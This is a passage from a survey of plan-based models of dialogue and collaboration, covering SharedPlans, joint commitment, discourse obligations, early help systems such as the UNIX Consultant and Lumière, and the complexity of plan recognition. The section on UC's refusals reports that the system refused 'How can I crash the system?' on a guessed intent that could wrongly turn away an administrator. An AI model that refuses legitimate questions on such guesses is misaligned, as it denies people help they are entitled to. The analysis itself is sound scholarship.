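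Moore and Pollack credited Grosz and Sidner with both intentional relations (dominance and satisfaction-precedence) and informational ones ("supports" and "generates"), so this is not an objection to Grosz and Sidner's whole approach. Their theory also allows private motives such as the party. But the husband may think that his wife wants him home for the sake of the shelves, when she mentioned the shelves only to get him home. He would then recognize her request but be wrong about which purpose dominates which. Marcu (2000) later addressed formally how intentions relate to rhetorical structure, using a text for which rhetorical judgments alone allowed five different analyses.

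The flywheel conversation is also difficult to explain because its purposes belong to two people. The apprentice's wish to find a screw contributes to the expert's wish that she remove the wheel. To connect these wishes, Grosz and Sidner had to assume that the apprentice adopts the expert's goal, along with whatever steps it requires, unless she says otherwise. They left a fuller account to a future theory of cooperation. Karen Lochbaum later based a procedure for recognizing segment purposes on a plan that both people share.

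## Is a conversation one speaker's plan or a plan that both share?

To explain the flywheel conversation, Grosz and Sidner had to assume that the apprentice adopts the expert's goals. In *Plans for Discourse* (1988), they looked for a better account. They objected that theories of plan inference usually gave one person all the control. In these theories, the speaker has a goal and a plan, and the hearer works out the plan and helps to carry it out. Grosz and Sidner called this the master-slave assumption and suspected that it came from studying single exchanges. In a longer conversation, two people may develop a plan that neither had at the start.

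Their earlier theory was also flawed because it described the expert's purpose as an intention that the apprentice intend to remove the flywheel. Philosophers had argued that people can intend only their own actions, and earlier work on plan inference had used intentions about other people's actions without defining that kind of intention.

### A tower of blue and green blocks

Suppose two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, decide to build a tower together. Grosz and Sidner argued that the children have one plan that includes actions by both of them. They rejected describing this as two plans, in which the first child plans a blue tower with gaps in it and the second plans a green tower with gaps exactly where the blue blocks will go.

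That argument appeals to intuition, but their example of lifting a piano makes the point more precise. One person can't sensibly intend to lift a piano by lifting one end unless she believes that someone else will lift the other end at the same time. Grosz and Sidner adapted Pollack's account of plans as beliefs and intentions to cover such cases. On their first definition, two people have a SharedPlan to lift the piano if:

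- they mutually believe that each can lift one end;
- they mutually believe that lifting both ends at once will lift the piano;
- each intends to lift one end, and to lift the piano by doing so;
- they mutually believe that each has these intentions.

Searle thought that joint action needed a special "we-intention." Grosz and Sidner instead used only individual intentions within a joint plan, and no participant in the plan intends another person's action.

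They added two default rules to explain how people arrive at such a plan. Under the first, if someone tells a cooperative partner that she wants the piano lifted, both can assume that she wants to form a SharedPlan, unless they both believe she can lift it alone. Her partner can agree by asking "Which end should I get?" or decline by saying "I hurt my back." The second rule applies once they are working on the plan. If she says "You get that end," and her partner believes that he can do so and that it will help, he adopts the intention unless he has a reason not to.

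### What a SharedPlan requires

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, found three faults in this first version. It required every joint action to break down directly into actions by individuals, it did not commit anyone to a partner's success, and it did not deal adequately with people who only partly know how to do what they agreed to do.

Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. For this to be a complete SharedPlan, they must meet these conditions:

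| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| Everyone is committed to the whole action | Kate and Dan each intend that the two of them make dinner |
| They mutually believe in a recipe for it | They agree on the three courses |
| Whoever has a part to do alone intends to do it, believes they can, and has an individual plan for it | Dan has a plan for the lasagna |
| People who have a part to do together have a SharedPlan for that part | They have a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert |
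| Everyone knows that the others meet these conditions and is committed to their success | Kate intends that Dan succeed with the lasagna |

The last row depends on the difference between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something happen. Dan intends to make the lasagna. Kate doesn't, but she can intend that he succeed, which gives her a reason to help him and to keep out of his way. For example, if they have only one suitable pan, they can't both plan to use it at the same time.

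Kate has to believe that there is some recipe Dan can follow for the lasagna, but she doesn't need to know the recipe herself. In the same way, a passenger can believe that the clerk knows which gate it is without knowing it herself. For the dessert, Kate and Dan both need to know the details.

People have a full SharedPlan when they meet all the conditions, and a partial one until then. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or chosen a recipe without deciding how to do each step. If she and Dan buy an unassembled bicycle, they may know at first only that the box contains instructions. Under the theory, even this counts as a partial plan to assemble the bicycle. People often begin to act before they have finished planning.

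Grosz and Kraus offered the definitions as a specification for designing agents, and did not claim to have fully described how people collaborate.

### Gaps in the plan as reasons to speak

In *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (1998), Lochbaum used the missing parts of a partial SharedPlan to explain why people start a new segment of a conversation. In her model, the purpose of a segment is always an intention that the two people form a full SharedPlan for something. The segment contributes to a larger one if completing its plan supplies a belief or intention that the larger segment's plan lacks.

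| What the larger plan lacks | How someone might start a segment about it |
|---|---|
| A plan for one of the parts | "Now remove the pump." |
| A condition that a step depends on | "I can't fit a new ic below it." |
| A recipe | "How shall we proceed?" |
| A way to identify something | "Which nodes could we divert the traffic to?" |

The last two questions come from a conversation between two people who look after a computer network. Lochbaum calls them the manager and the presenter. Their partial plan develops as follows:

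1. The manager says that node39, one of the machines on the network, seems to need maintenance. The presenter agrees, so they have a SharedPlan to maintain it, but no recipe.
2. The presenter asks "How shall we proceed?" to fill this gap. They agree to divert the traffic to another node and then replace node39 with a higher-capacity switch.
3. They now have a recipe, but one of its steps has a blank in it. Nobody can divert the traffic without knowing where to send it, so the manager asks which nodes they could use.
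4. The presenter puts up a diagram and suggests node41, which looks able to take the extra load for a while.
5. The manager agrees, and the presenter diverts the traffic.

The question about nodes doesn't belong to the segment about the recipe, because people can know a recipe without knowing which objects they will use. But the recipe has to come first, since it is the reason they need another node.

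Suppose the presenter had answered the question with "the node with the lightest traffic." This might correctly describe node41, but the manager couldn't use it to divert the traffic unless she could tell which node it described. The name "node41" is a better answer for this purpose, though Lochbaum points out that an internal name would be just as useless if the manager didn't recognize it. The diagram helps because it lets her see which node the presenter means. The presenter should also choose a node with the task in mind, perhaps preferring one close to node39 over a more distant one with less traffic.

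The description a person needs to identify an object depends on what they want to do. To send a letter to John's house, they need the postal address. To visit him, it may be enough to know that his is the only yellow house on Cherry Street. Lochbaum represents this by collecting all the descriptions that a person believes fit the same object and checking whether one of them suits the action. Her theory does not explain how to decide which descriptions are suitable, which she leaves to a function she calls a kind of "oracle."

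Knowing the larger plan also prevents some bad responses. When the user of the diagram editor complains that a new concept won't fit, a system that considered only the lack of space might clear the screen. That would make room but hide the "employee" concept, which she needs for the next step. Lochbaum objected that Litman's program only connects this complaint to the request that follows it ("Can you move it up?"), without recognizing that both belong to a segment about making space.

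Lochbaum implemented the theory in a working system. Its rule for recognizing a new segment works only if the speaker reveals at the start what she wants the two of them to do. Its procedure for fitting later remarks into the plan handles only remarks about a single action. When the system can't explain a remark, it reports the recipe it tried and why that recipe failed. Lochbaum left the negotiation that should follow to later research.

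### Driving in convoy

Cohen and Levesque developed a rival account that starts from commitment. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following the rules of the road, but Cohen and Levesque (1991) observe in *Teamwork* that nobody would call this teamwork. A convoy seems different, and in *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) asked how it differs.

Suppose Ann is driving ahead of Bob to lead him home because he doesn't know the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. Levesque and colleagues considered this essentially Grosz and Sidner's original model, and argued that it isn't enough. If Ann realizes that she doesn't know where Bob lives, she has to give up her intention to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off. If Bob recognizes a street, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery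 without telling her.

The convoy can fail even if both drivers are considerate and neither makes such a discovery. If Bob pulls over with engine trouble, Ann may conclude that he now knows the way, and drive on. Bob may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

It might seem that both should simply keep the goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it or never will. But a rational person who privately learns that a goal is impossible can't keep pursuing it. Levesque and colleagues therefore defined a weaker attitude that survives such a discovery. With p for the goal, x has a weak goal relative to a partner y in any of these cases:

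| What x believes | What x wants |
|---|---|
| x doesn't believe that p is true yet | p to become true |
| p is true | x and y to mutually believe that p is true |
| p can never be true | x and y to mutually believe that p can never be true |

Two people are jointly committed to p if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it to become true. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

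The duty to tell a partner follows from this definition. When Bob realizes that he knows the way, he no longer has to follow Ann, but he now has the goal of telling her, perhaps by flashing his lights. Ann can therefore rely on him to signal instead of interpreting every stop and turn. Levesque and colleagues think the same need for mutual belief explains why people say "OK" and "uh-huh" so often when they work together. They also use it to explain why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, since a party must be able to show that it did what it promised. The theory assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, so it doesn't cover a convoy whose drivers lose all contact.

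The convoy argument works against the first version of SharedPlans, but Grosz and Kraus later added commitments to the partner's success. In the later version, Ann intends that Bob succeed in following her, so she has a reason to go back if he stops with engine trouble. The two theories differ more if Ann realizes that she doesn't know the way. A joint commitment leaves her with the goal of telling Bob. The conditions for a SharedPlan don't explicitly require her to tell him, and it is harder to derive that requirement from her commitment to a convoy that she now thinks is impossible.

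SharedPlans are more useful than joint commitments for explaining what the partners need to discuss. A joint commitment doesn't by itself include a recipe or specify who does what, so it doesn't explain why the network manager needs the name of a node.

Both theories rely on mutual belief, which may be more than joint action requires. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, use an example to argue that people can act jointly without it. They propose a variant, action-stamped common belief, and show that it is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for joint action.

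### When partners disagree

People who have agreed to work together may still disagree about what to do. In *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Chu-Carroll and Carberry dealt with this by treating each remark as a proposal. The partner evaluates it and either accepts it or suggests a change. The suggestion is itself a proposal, so the first person can evaluate and change it too.

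Their prototype advises university students. A student says that she wants to satisfy her seminar requirement, then asks "Who is teaching AI?" The system infers that she is proposing to take AI for that purpose. Starting with the most general part of her plan, it then checks whether each step contributes to the next, whether she can do it, and whether the system can identify a substantially better option. It works in this order to avoid improving a step that serves no purpose.

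AI is not a seminar course, so the first check fails. The system tells the student that the course won't satisfy the requirement, and why. It doesn't say who teaches the course, because the conflict has made her question unnecessary. This is like telling a driver that the service station is closed without saying where it is, and it carries the same risk. The student never said she wanted to take AI as her seminar. If she only wanted to know who taught it, the system has corrected a proposal she didn't make and left her question unanswered. She can at least object, since the system's reply is also open to negotiation.

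In the second example, the student's plan would work. She wants to satisfy a theory requirement and asks who is teaching CS621, but the system knows that CS601 also qualifies. To compare them, it multiplies the strength of each of her preferences by how closely the course matches it (from 1 for a weak match to 3 for an exact one):

| Preference | Strength | CS601: match | CS601: score | CS621: match | CS621: score |
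|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. | 6 | 3 | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Moderately difficult | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy workload | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Covers formal languages | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | | | 43 | | 29 |

The system recommends CS601 and gives the two reasons that contributed most to the course's lead, its meeting time and its content. The system is not allowed to change the plan until she agrees.

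Chu-Carroll and Carberry think an adviser who knows of a much better option and keeps quiet has failed as a collaborator. On this view, a collaborator should sometimes volunteer information even when nothing obstructs the user's plan. However, good advice depends on an accurate record of the student's preferences, and the researchers reported no trial with students.

The system can also dispute a reason without disputing the conclusion. If a student says that Dr. Brown must be teaching AI because he is a full professor, the system can object that being a full professor is not evidence that he teaches the course.

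### Why answer a stranger?

When a stranger in the street asks, "Do you have the time?", people usually respond, even if they don't care whether the stranger catches a train. Traum and Allen argue in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* that neither SharedPlans nor joint intentions easily explain this, because both require a good deal of cooperation. They propose that a question creates an obligation to respond, and that people learn this obligation as they grow up.

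Their rules are simple:

| What happens | What someone is obliged to do |
|---|---|
| A person promises to do something or accepts a request | That person must do it |
| A person makes a request | The hearer must accept or reject it |
| A person asks a question | The hearer must answer it |
| A hearer doesn't understand an utterance, or finds something wrong with it | The hearer must repair it |

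An obligation is different from a goal: a child may have to apologize to her brother without wanting to. People can break their obligations, but others may then hold them to account. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can meet the obligation to respond by saying so.

One could reply that the stranger and the passer-by do share a plan, but only for the conversation. Grosz and Sidner had distinguished collaboration on a task, such as writing a paper, from collaboration on the talk itself, such as taking turns and giving enough information. People could cooperate in the talk without caring about each other's further goals. Traum and Allen object that similar proposals don't explain why people cooperate even that far.

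Their example of a politician at a press conference is harder for plan theorists to explain. The politician doesn't want the reporter to learn the answer, so she has no reason to adopt the reporter's goal. She still says something, because silence would break the rule that questions should get a response. An ordinary plan could also explain her behavior, since she may want to avoid looking evasive, but she would want this only because people expect a response.

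The obligation to respond doesn't determine what a helpful person should say. It doesn't explain why a clerk adds the gate, or why "node41" is a better answer than "the node with the lightest traffic." Traum and Allen agree that obligations supplement the plan-based model rather than replace it. They think everyday exchanges seldom need the complex inference of intentions that some other interactions may require.

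### Planning rail freight with a computer

Several groups built programs that worked with a user on a plan. Charles Rich and Sidner based Collagen, a toolkit for collaborative software agents, on SharedPlans. Allen's group at Rochester built the TRAINS systems and later TRIPS. *Integrating Natural Language Understanding and Plan Reasoning in the TRAINS-93 Conversation System*, by Traum, Allen and colleagues, describes the fourth TRAINS prototype, which helps a user schedule rail freight.

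TRAINS-93 deals with its obligations first. It then says anything it already intended to say, and checks whether both sides have understood and accepted the latest proposals. It pursues its own goals only after these steps. The system can therefore switch between following and leading. If the user asks for oranges to go to Bath and then stops talking, the system has nothing left to answer, so it works on the plan and proposes the next steps.

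Ferguson and Allen, in *Generic Plan Recognition for Dialogue Systems*, explain how the system fits each remark into the shared plan. It represents the plan as a network of events and facts and looks for the shortest way to connect the remark to it. In one of their examples, the user wants to make orange juice:

1. The user states the goal, and the system adds making juice to an empty plan.
2. The user mentions oranges at Avon and a juice factory at Bath. The system already knows about both, so it takes the remark as a suggestion to use them. Avon has no factory, so the system adds a step that moves the oranges to Bath.
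3. The user says that engine E3 will reach Avon at 3 p.m. Nothing in the plan uses an engine yet. The system finds a connection by adding two steps: the engine will pull a freight car, and the car will carry the oranges.
4. The user asks whether to ship the oranges. This step is already in the plan, so the system says "Ok," which also implicitly accepts the rest.
5. The system fills in the remaining details but finds two cars that could carry the oranges. It chooses one and asks whether to start loading it.

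The search has a depth limit, because a long chain of extra steps probably means the system has misunderstood the user. Traum and colleagues use the result to decide how the system should reply. If the system finds no connection, or several equally good ones, it should ask for clarification. If the only connection requires many unstated steps, it may be better to check them with the user. If the suggestion fits but would make a poor plan, the system can reject it and offer another.

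Working with a user also makes planning easier for the system. Building a plan from scratch can require a huge search, but checking the user's suggestion is often much simpler. When the system can't choose between two alternatives, it can ask which one the user prefers.

TRAINS-93 could interpret the user's side of a slightly edited conversation about shipping oranges, give suitable replies, and build a plan that its simulated railway could carry out. A person had played the system in the original recording. Traum and colleagues reported no success rate with new users and acknowledged that the system's knowledge was still very limited.

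## How did early help systems work out what users wanted and knew?

People who seek advice are often less clear about what they want than the user of TRAINS-93, who knew what the trains were for. Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982), in *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, studied listeners' calls to a financial adviser on a radio show. Callers often did not ask for the information they needed, and some already had a solution in mind and wanted the adviser's opinion of it. Caller and adviser therefore negotiated over what the problem was and what to do about it. Most expert systems of the time left little room for negotiation because they collected facts from the user and then gave a conclusion. The study did not test a computer program.

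The MACSYMA Advisor was one of the first programs to give advice about using a computer. Genesereth's *An Automated Consultant for MACSYMA* described it as a separate program that talked in English with users of MACSYMA, an algebra and calculus program, about their difficulties. The Advisor relied on an explicit model of what the user knew, wanted and planned to do. It got much of its evidence about the plan from the record of the user's commands.

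Suppose a user wants to solve a quadratic equation. She extracts the three coefficients with a command called COEFF, puts them into the quadratic formula and gets a wrong answer. Genesereth used an example much like this one, in which the Advisor reasons roughly as follows:

1. The formula uses the results of COEFF, so she must have expected those results to be the coefficients.
2. COEFF gives the right coefficients only if the user has first multiplied out the brackets, and she hasn't.
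3. Her plan would work if COEFF had no such restriction, so she probably doesn't know about it.
4. The Advisor asks whether she expected COEFF to return the coefficient. If she says yes, it explains the restriction and suggests another command.

Pollack's consultant used the same kind of explanation when she assumed that the user knew a rule with one condition missing. The Advisor asked before it explained because the commands alone might have had other explanations, such as a typing error. It could follow sequential or nested commands, but not loops or user-defined functions. Genesereth's short account describes these limits but gives no results from a trial with users.

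### From a question to a reply

The UNIX Consultant (UC), built at Berkeley in the 1980s, had to infer what users wanted and knew from the conversation alone. UNIX is an operating system that people controlled by typing short commands, such as "rm" to delete a file. In *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project*, Wilensky, Chin and colleagues explain that they chose consulting partly because a consultant can be useful without always having an answer, whereas a program that users must go through to operate the computer leaves them stuck when it fails.

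When someone asks "Do you know how to print a file on the Imagen?" (a laser printer), UC works through these steps:

1. The parser represents the sentence as a question about whether UC knows a way to print the file.
2. Another component makes general concepts more specific. In a question about deleting a file, for instance, it replaces "deletion" with "file deletion," because UC stores its knowledge of the command under the narrower concept.
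3. The goal analyzer compares the question with the first steps of the conversational plans in its memory. Two of them fit. The user may want to find out whether UC knows how to print the file, or may want to learn how.
4. The user probably believes already that UC knows, so the first goal would be pointless. The analyzer chooses the second.
5. UC adopts the goal that the user should know how to print the file, and its planner finds the command, "lpr -Pip."
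6. UC decides how much of this the user needs to hear, and puts it into English.

Perrault and Allen's program needed a chain of inferences to get from a question like this to a request. UC needs only one, because its memory contains a plan for learning how to do something by asking whether the hearer knows how. It still uses a version of their test for pointless plans to choose between the readings. If UC assumes the user already knows how to print on the Imagen, it rules out the request reading and treats the question as a test of what UC knows.

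The goals UC infers also affect how much it adds to an answer. When a user asks "Is rn used to rename files?", UC replies that "rn" is for reading news and then gives the command for renaming files. It says more than "no" because the user might want to know what "rn" does or how to rename files.

UC can also correct a user's false assumption. The command "ls" lists the files in a directory, and at the time it ignored any option it didn't recognize, so a true answer to "What does ls -v do?" would be that it lists the files. UC instead replies that "ls" has no "-v" option. But a program that has no record of an option can't normally tell whether the user is mistaken or its own knowledge is incomplete. Kaplan's CO-OP avoided this problem by treating its database as complete. UC stores facts about the limits of its knowledge, including the fact that its records cover every option of every simple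 command. Since "ls" is a simple command and UC has no record of "-v", it can conclude that the option doesn't exist.

These steps ran in one direction, which caused trouble when a later one failed. If someone asked how to edit Joe's file, the planner might find that the file was protected. A human consultant might then suggest copying the file and editing the copy. UC couldn't do the same, because it had no way to return to the goal analyzer and look for a further goal behind the first one.

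### What novices and experts are likely to know

*Intelligent Agents as a Basis for Natural Language Interfaces* (Chin, 1988) describes KNOME, the part of UC that estimates what a user knows. KNOME infers the user's level from the conversation. Chin rejected asking users to rate themselves, because their idea of an "intermediate" might differ from the system's definition, and rejected a quiz because it would take too long for someone who had only one question.

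It divides users into four classes and most facts about UNIX into three levels of difficulty, according to when a typical user learns them:

| Class of user | Simple facts | Mundane facts | Complex facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | All | All | Most |
| Intermediate | All | Most | A few |
| Beginner | Most | A few | None |
| Novice | A few | None | None |

The command "rm" is simple, the text editor "vi" is mundane, and the search command "grep" is complex. A fourth category, esoteric, holds facts that people learn only for a special purpose, such as the commands for simulating an electronic circuit. A beginner may know some of these facts even when an expert does not.

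KNOME can use the table in both directions. If it has classified someone as an intermediate, it can predict that they know "rm." If someone asks how to delete a file, KNOME infers that they don't know "rm" and can't be an intermediate or an expert, because both know all simple facts. People also reveal what they know by using a technical term correctly.

The program rates each class on a nine-step scale from false to true. It begins with a slight preference for "beginner," because more of UC's users were beginners. Chin gives records of two sessions that both end with the question "What does rwho do?":

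| User | Evidence | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None yet | Uncertain | Somewhat likely | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| First | Asks how to display a file (simple) | Somewhat likely | Uncertain | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| First | Asks how to print a file (simple) | Likely | Somewhat unlikely | – | – |
| First | Asks what "rwho" does (mundane) | **Chosen** | – | – | – |
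| Second | Mentions the "inode" of a file (complex) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Somewhat unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Second | Asks how to find the inode (complex) | – | – | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Second | Asks what "rwho" does (mundane) | – | – | **Chosen** | Ruled out |

The second user's first question shows that she knows a file has an inode, an internal record that UNIX keeps about it, so she can't be a novice or a beginner. It also shows that she doesn't know the command for finding the inode, which makes her a little less likely to be an expert. Her question about "rwho" then rules out her being an expert.

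UC tells the novice that "rwho" lists all the users on the network, with their terminals and login times, and tells the second user that "rwho" is like "who" but covers the whole network. The shorter answer would be useless to someone who didn't know "who." UC also gives the novice examples of how to type the commands for displaying and printing a file, but gives the second user only "ls -i" for finding the inode.

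When two classes are equally likely, KNOME places the user in the lower one for the time being. It risks giving an explanation the user doesn't need because overestimating the user could mean leaving out something essential.

Chin based the classes on an informal survey of UC's programmers who had worked as UNIX consultants, rather than on measurements of what users knew. KNOME usually settles on a class after about three exchanges and never changes it. This may be adequate for short sessions, but it can misclassify people who come from another system. Someone who tries to delete a file with "del," the command in Microsoft's DOS, shows that he doesn't know "rm." The rules in the table then exclude him from the intermediate and expert classes, even if he understands files well and only needs the new name.

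Wilensky's group found another fault when someone asked UC the same question twice and got no answer the second time. After the first answer, the user model recorded that the user knew the information. UC removed everything the user already knew from its second answer, which left nothing to say. People who repeat a question may not have understood the reply, and Chin points out that human consultants can see confusion in a client's face.

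### Requests that UC refused

Chin argued that a consultant needs goals of its own. If it simply adopted the user's goals, it would have no reason to refuse a harmful request. When someone asks "How can I crash the system?", UC replies, "I'm sorry, I cannot tell you." It reaches this answer as follows:

1. The goal analyzer infers that the user wants to crash the system.
2. This conflicts with UC's permanent goal of preserving the system, so UC adopts the goal of preventing the crash.
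3. The user doesn't know how to crash the system and wants to find out, so UC also adopts the goal of keeping the user from finding out.
4. This conflicts with UC's goal of helping the user. UC ranks preserving the system above its role as a consultant, so it abandons the goal of helping.

The refusal depends on the first step, which is a guess. An administrator who wants to prevent crashes might ask the same question, much as a hygiene inspector might ask where the steaks are. Wilensky and colleagues acknowledged that UC had information on only a few kinds of threat to the system.

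In another of Chin's examples, a user asks how to delete someone else's file without having permission to write to it. The user wrongly thinks that deleting a file requires this permission, when it requires permission to write to the directory that contains the file. Correcting the mistake would help the user delete the file, so a good consultant should refuse and leave the mistake uncorrected. Pollack's rules for replying to mistaken plans don't cover this case.

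UC's developers called it a prototype and did not intend it for everyday use. It covered only part of the UNIX file system, and Chin estimated that it would need several orders of magnitude more knowledge to solve a reasonable share of users' problems. A typical reply took 6 to 10 seconds. The evidence for UC consists of sample sessions and records of its reasoning, and includes no trial of whether it helped people get their work done.

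### A photocopier that assumed a plan

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes watching people use the help system on a large photocopier at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto. The system asked users about the copying job, such as whether the original was a bound document and whether they wanted two-sided copies. It then chose a plan based on their answers and displayed instructions for each step.

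Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time. They worked in pairs, so they naturally discussed what they thought was happening. She arranged each transcript in four columns:

| Column | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Users, not available to the machine | What they said, looked at and tried |
| Users, available to the machine | Actions it could detect, such as pressing a button |
| Machine, available to the users | What it displayed and did |
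| Design rationale | What the designer meant the display to achieve |

The first column contained most of the evidence that a person in the room would have used. The machine had access only to the second column, and it treated each action it detected as a step in the plan it had chosen.

One difficulty arose when the machine displayed the same instruction twice. To copy several pages of a book, users had to repeat a set of steps for each page, so the designer meant the repeated instruction as "now do the next page." But people also repeat an instruction when someone has carried it out wrongly, so users could think they had made a mistake when everything was going well. The machine could also register a mistaken action as the correct next step and continue with its instructions while the users went further wrong. This is a misunderstanding in Hirst and colleagues' sense.

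Suchman concluded that plans don't determine what people do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water has to respond to the current. The plan is useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to respond. She thought planning researchers, including those who developed the plan-based theory of speech acts, had mistaken such plans for the mechanism that produces action.

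Alonso Vera and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied to Suchman in *Situated Action* (1993). They argued that programs that reason with symbols can also perceive their surroundings and adjust what they do, and that a plan need not specify every movement in advance. In their view, such programs could explain the behavior Suchman described, and she had not shown that people act without internal representations.

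This reply is a good defense of planning in general, but it would not have fixed the help system. A program that could revise its plan would still have needed some sign that the users had made a mistake, and the clearest signs were often in conversations it had no access to. Suchman's transcripts show how such misreadings arise, but not how often they occur or whether the users would have done better with a printed manual.

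### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Some help systems of the 1980s offered help before users asked for it. Chin mentions WIZARD, which monitored people's use of the VMS operating system and opened a help window when it detected inefficient use of a command. In 1993, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research began Lumière, a more ambitious project of this kind, which they described in *The Lumière Project* (1998).

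The researchers started with an experiment in which people worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel. They told the participants that an experimental help system would follow their work and offer advice, when in fact human experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed the suggestions. Like Suchman's photocopier, the experts could not hear what the users were thinking or ask them directly.

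The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain, and wrong advice could do harm. Users tended to assume that a suggestion was relevant and try the features it mentioned. An expert watching the screen could take this as confirmation of the original guess and give more advice based on it. The experts learned to be more cautious and to make their advice conditional on what the user wanted.

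Lumière represented this uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by probabilities. The variables included the user's goal, level of expertise and need for help. Several kinds of behavior counted as evidence:

- browsing through menus, which might mean that the user was looking for a command;
- pausing after a burst of activity;
- undoing an action or closing a dialog box at once;
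- selecting a particular object, such as a chart.

None of these is conclusive. A user might pause to think about a problem with the software or to answer the telephone. The network combined the evidence to estimate how likely each goal was, and gave recent actions more weight than older ones. If the user typed a question, its words counted as evidence too. The prototype also kept a profile of what each user seemed to know, and could weigh the likely benefit of offering help against the cost of interrupting. (Horvitz later developed this comparison into a rule for acting or asking.)

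Microsoft used part of this work in the Office Assistant, the animated character it introduced with Office 97. The Assistant used Bayesian methods to interpret typed questions, but Microsoft left out much of the rest:

| Feature | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the user | Lasting profile of the user's skills | No such profile |
| Recent actions | Rich combinations of actions over time | A small set of recent actions |
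| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Interpreted mainly from the words |
| Unrequested help | Based on the probability that the user needed it and the value of offering it | Mostly simple rules |

A rule could lead the Assistant to offer help with a letter when someone typed an opening such as "Dear." This is plan inference from a single clue, and the inference may well be correct. But someone writing a letter doesn't necessarily want help, and without a lasting profile, the Assistant couldn't learn that a particular user had written hundreds of letters without help.

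Many users found the Assistant intrusive, and its default character, a paperclip known as Clippy, became a standard joke about unwanted help. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, made fun of Clippy in its advertising, and removed the Assistant from Office 2007. Users were complaining about the released Assistant, so their complaints don't show how they would have received the full Lumière model. The experiments with hidden experts don't show this either, because they tested human advice and were used to guide the design.

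## Why is plan inference hard to compute, and what replaced it?

Lumière's designers listed a user's possible goals in advance, so the program only had to estimate how likely each one was. A program that reasons backward from an utterance, as Allen's did, has to construct the candidate plans itself. Kautz complained that reversing rules in this way produces "staggering numbers of possible plans," and that nothing in the theory determined which rule to apply or when to stop.

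Plan inference is difficult for three reasons. Several plans may fit the same words, and a faster computer can't supply the evidence needed to choose between them. Even when one plan is clearly the best, finding it takes a lot of computation. And the logic of belief describes agents who believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which neither people nor programs can do.

The search is expensive because the choices multiply. If each inference step allows *b* continuations and the chain is *d* steps long, there are *b* to the power *d* chains. The derivation of a request from "Do you have the salt?" took five steps. Four remarks of that kind take twenty, if the hearer considers every combination of their readings:

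| Continuations at each step | Salt request (5 steps) | Four such remarks (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 243 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 95 trillion |

The numbers of continuations are only illustrative. With three continuations per step, a program that checked a million chains a second would need almost an hour for the four remarks. With five per step, it would need about three years. Rating heuristics mattered so much because there is nothing to search when each step has only one continuation.

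These figures count chains, but different chains can lead to the same plan, and Kautz's program took advantage of this. Someone making marinara sauce may be making spaghetti marinara, which is a pasta dish, or chicken marinara, which is a meat dish. Either way they are preparing a meal, so the program joins the two chains at that point and stores the rest only once. The resulting graph can still grow exponentially in the worst case, but in all of Kautz's examples it was smaller than the plan hierarchy it came from.

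### What the theorems cover

A problem is tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A program can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but no known method always finds a solution that quickly. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, although a program can solve them with a modest amount of memory.

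In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied how hard it is to decide whether any plan reaches a given goal. He used STRIPS operators without variables, so moving the robot from *a* to *b* and from *a* to *c* count as different operators. The problem is PSPACE-complete even if each operator has at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two postconditions (statements that it makes true or false).

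If operators can only make statements true, the problem becomes NP-complete, because no plan needs more steps than there are statements to make true. It becomes tractable under any of these restrictions:

- every operator has only positive preconditions and a single postcondition;
- every operator has at most one precondition, and the number of goals has a fixed limit;
- operators have no preconditions.

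The robot and box example satisfies none of the conditions on operators. Moving the robot has two postconditions, since the robot leaves one place and arrives at another, and pushing the box has two preconditions. In February 2026, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, were still trying to determine whether planning is NP-complete when each operator has one precondition and one effect, though it was already known to be NP-hard.

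Bylander's results are about making plans, and they matter for plan inference when a hearer knows the speaker's goal but has to work out how the speaker could reach it. Kautz avoided that step by assuming a fixed hierarchy of known plans. His observer has to explain the observed actions with as few top-level plans as possible. But finding the minimum requires checking whether a set of logical sentences is consistent, which no program can do in every case. Kautz's implementation therefore makes only some of the theory's inferences, and it can return a "best" explanation that contradicts itself.

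Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle write in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* that Marc Vilain translated Kautz's hierarchies into grammars in 1990, so that recognizing a plan became like parsing a sentence. Vilain showed that recognition is NP-complete when the hierarchy contains abstract actions and leaves the order of some steps open. He also found easier classes of the problem.

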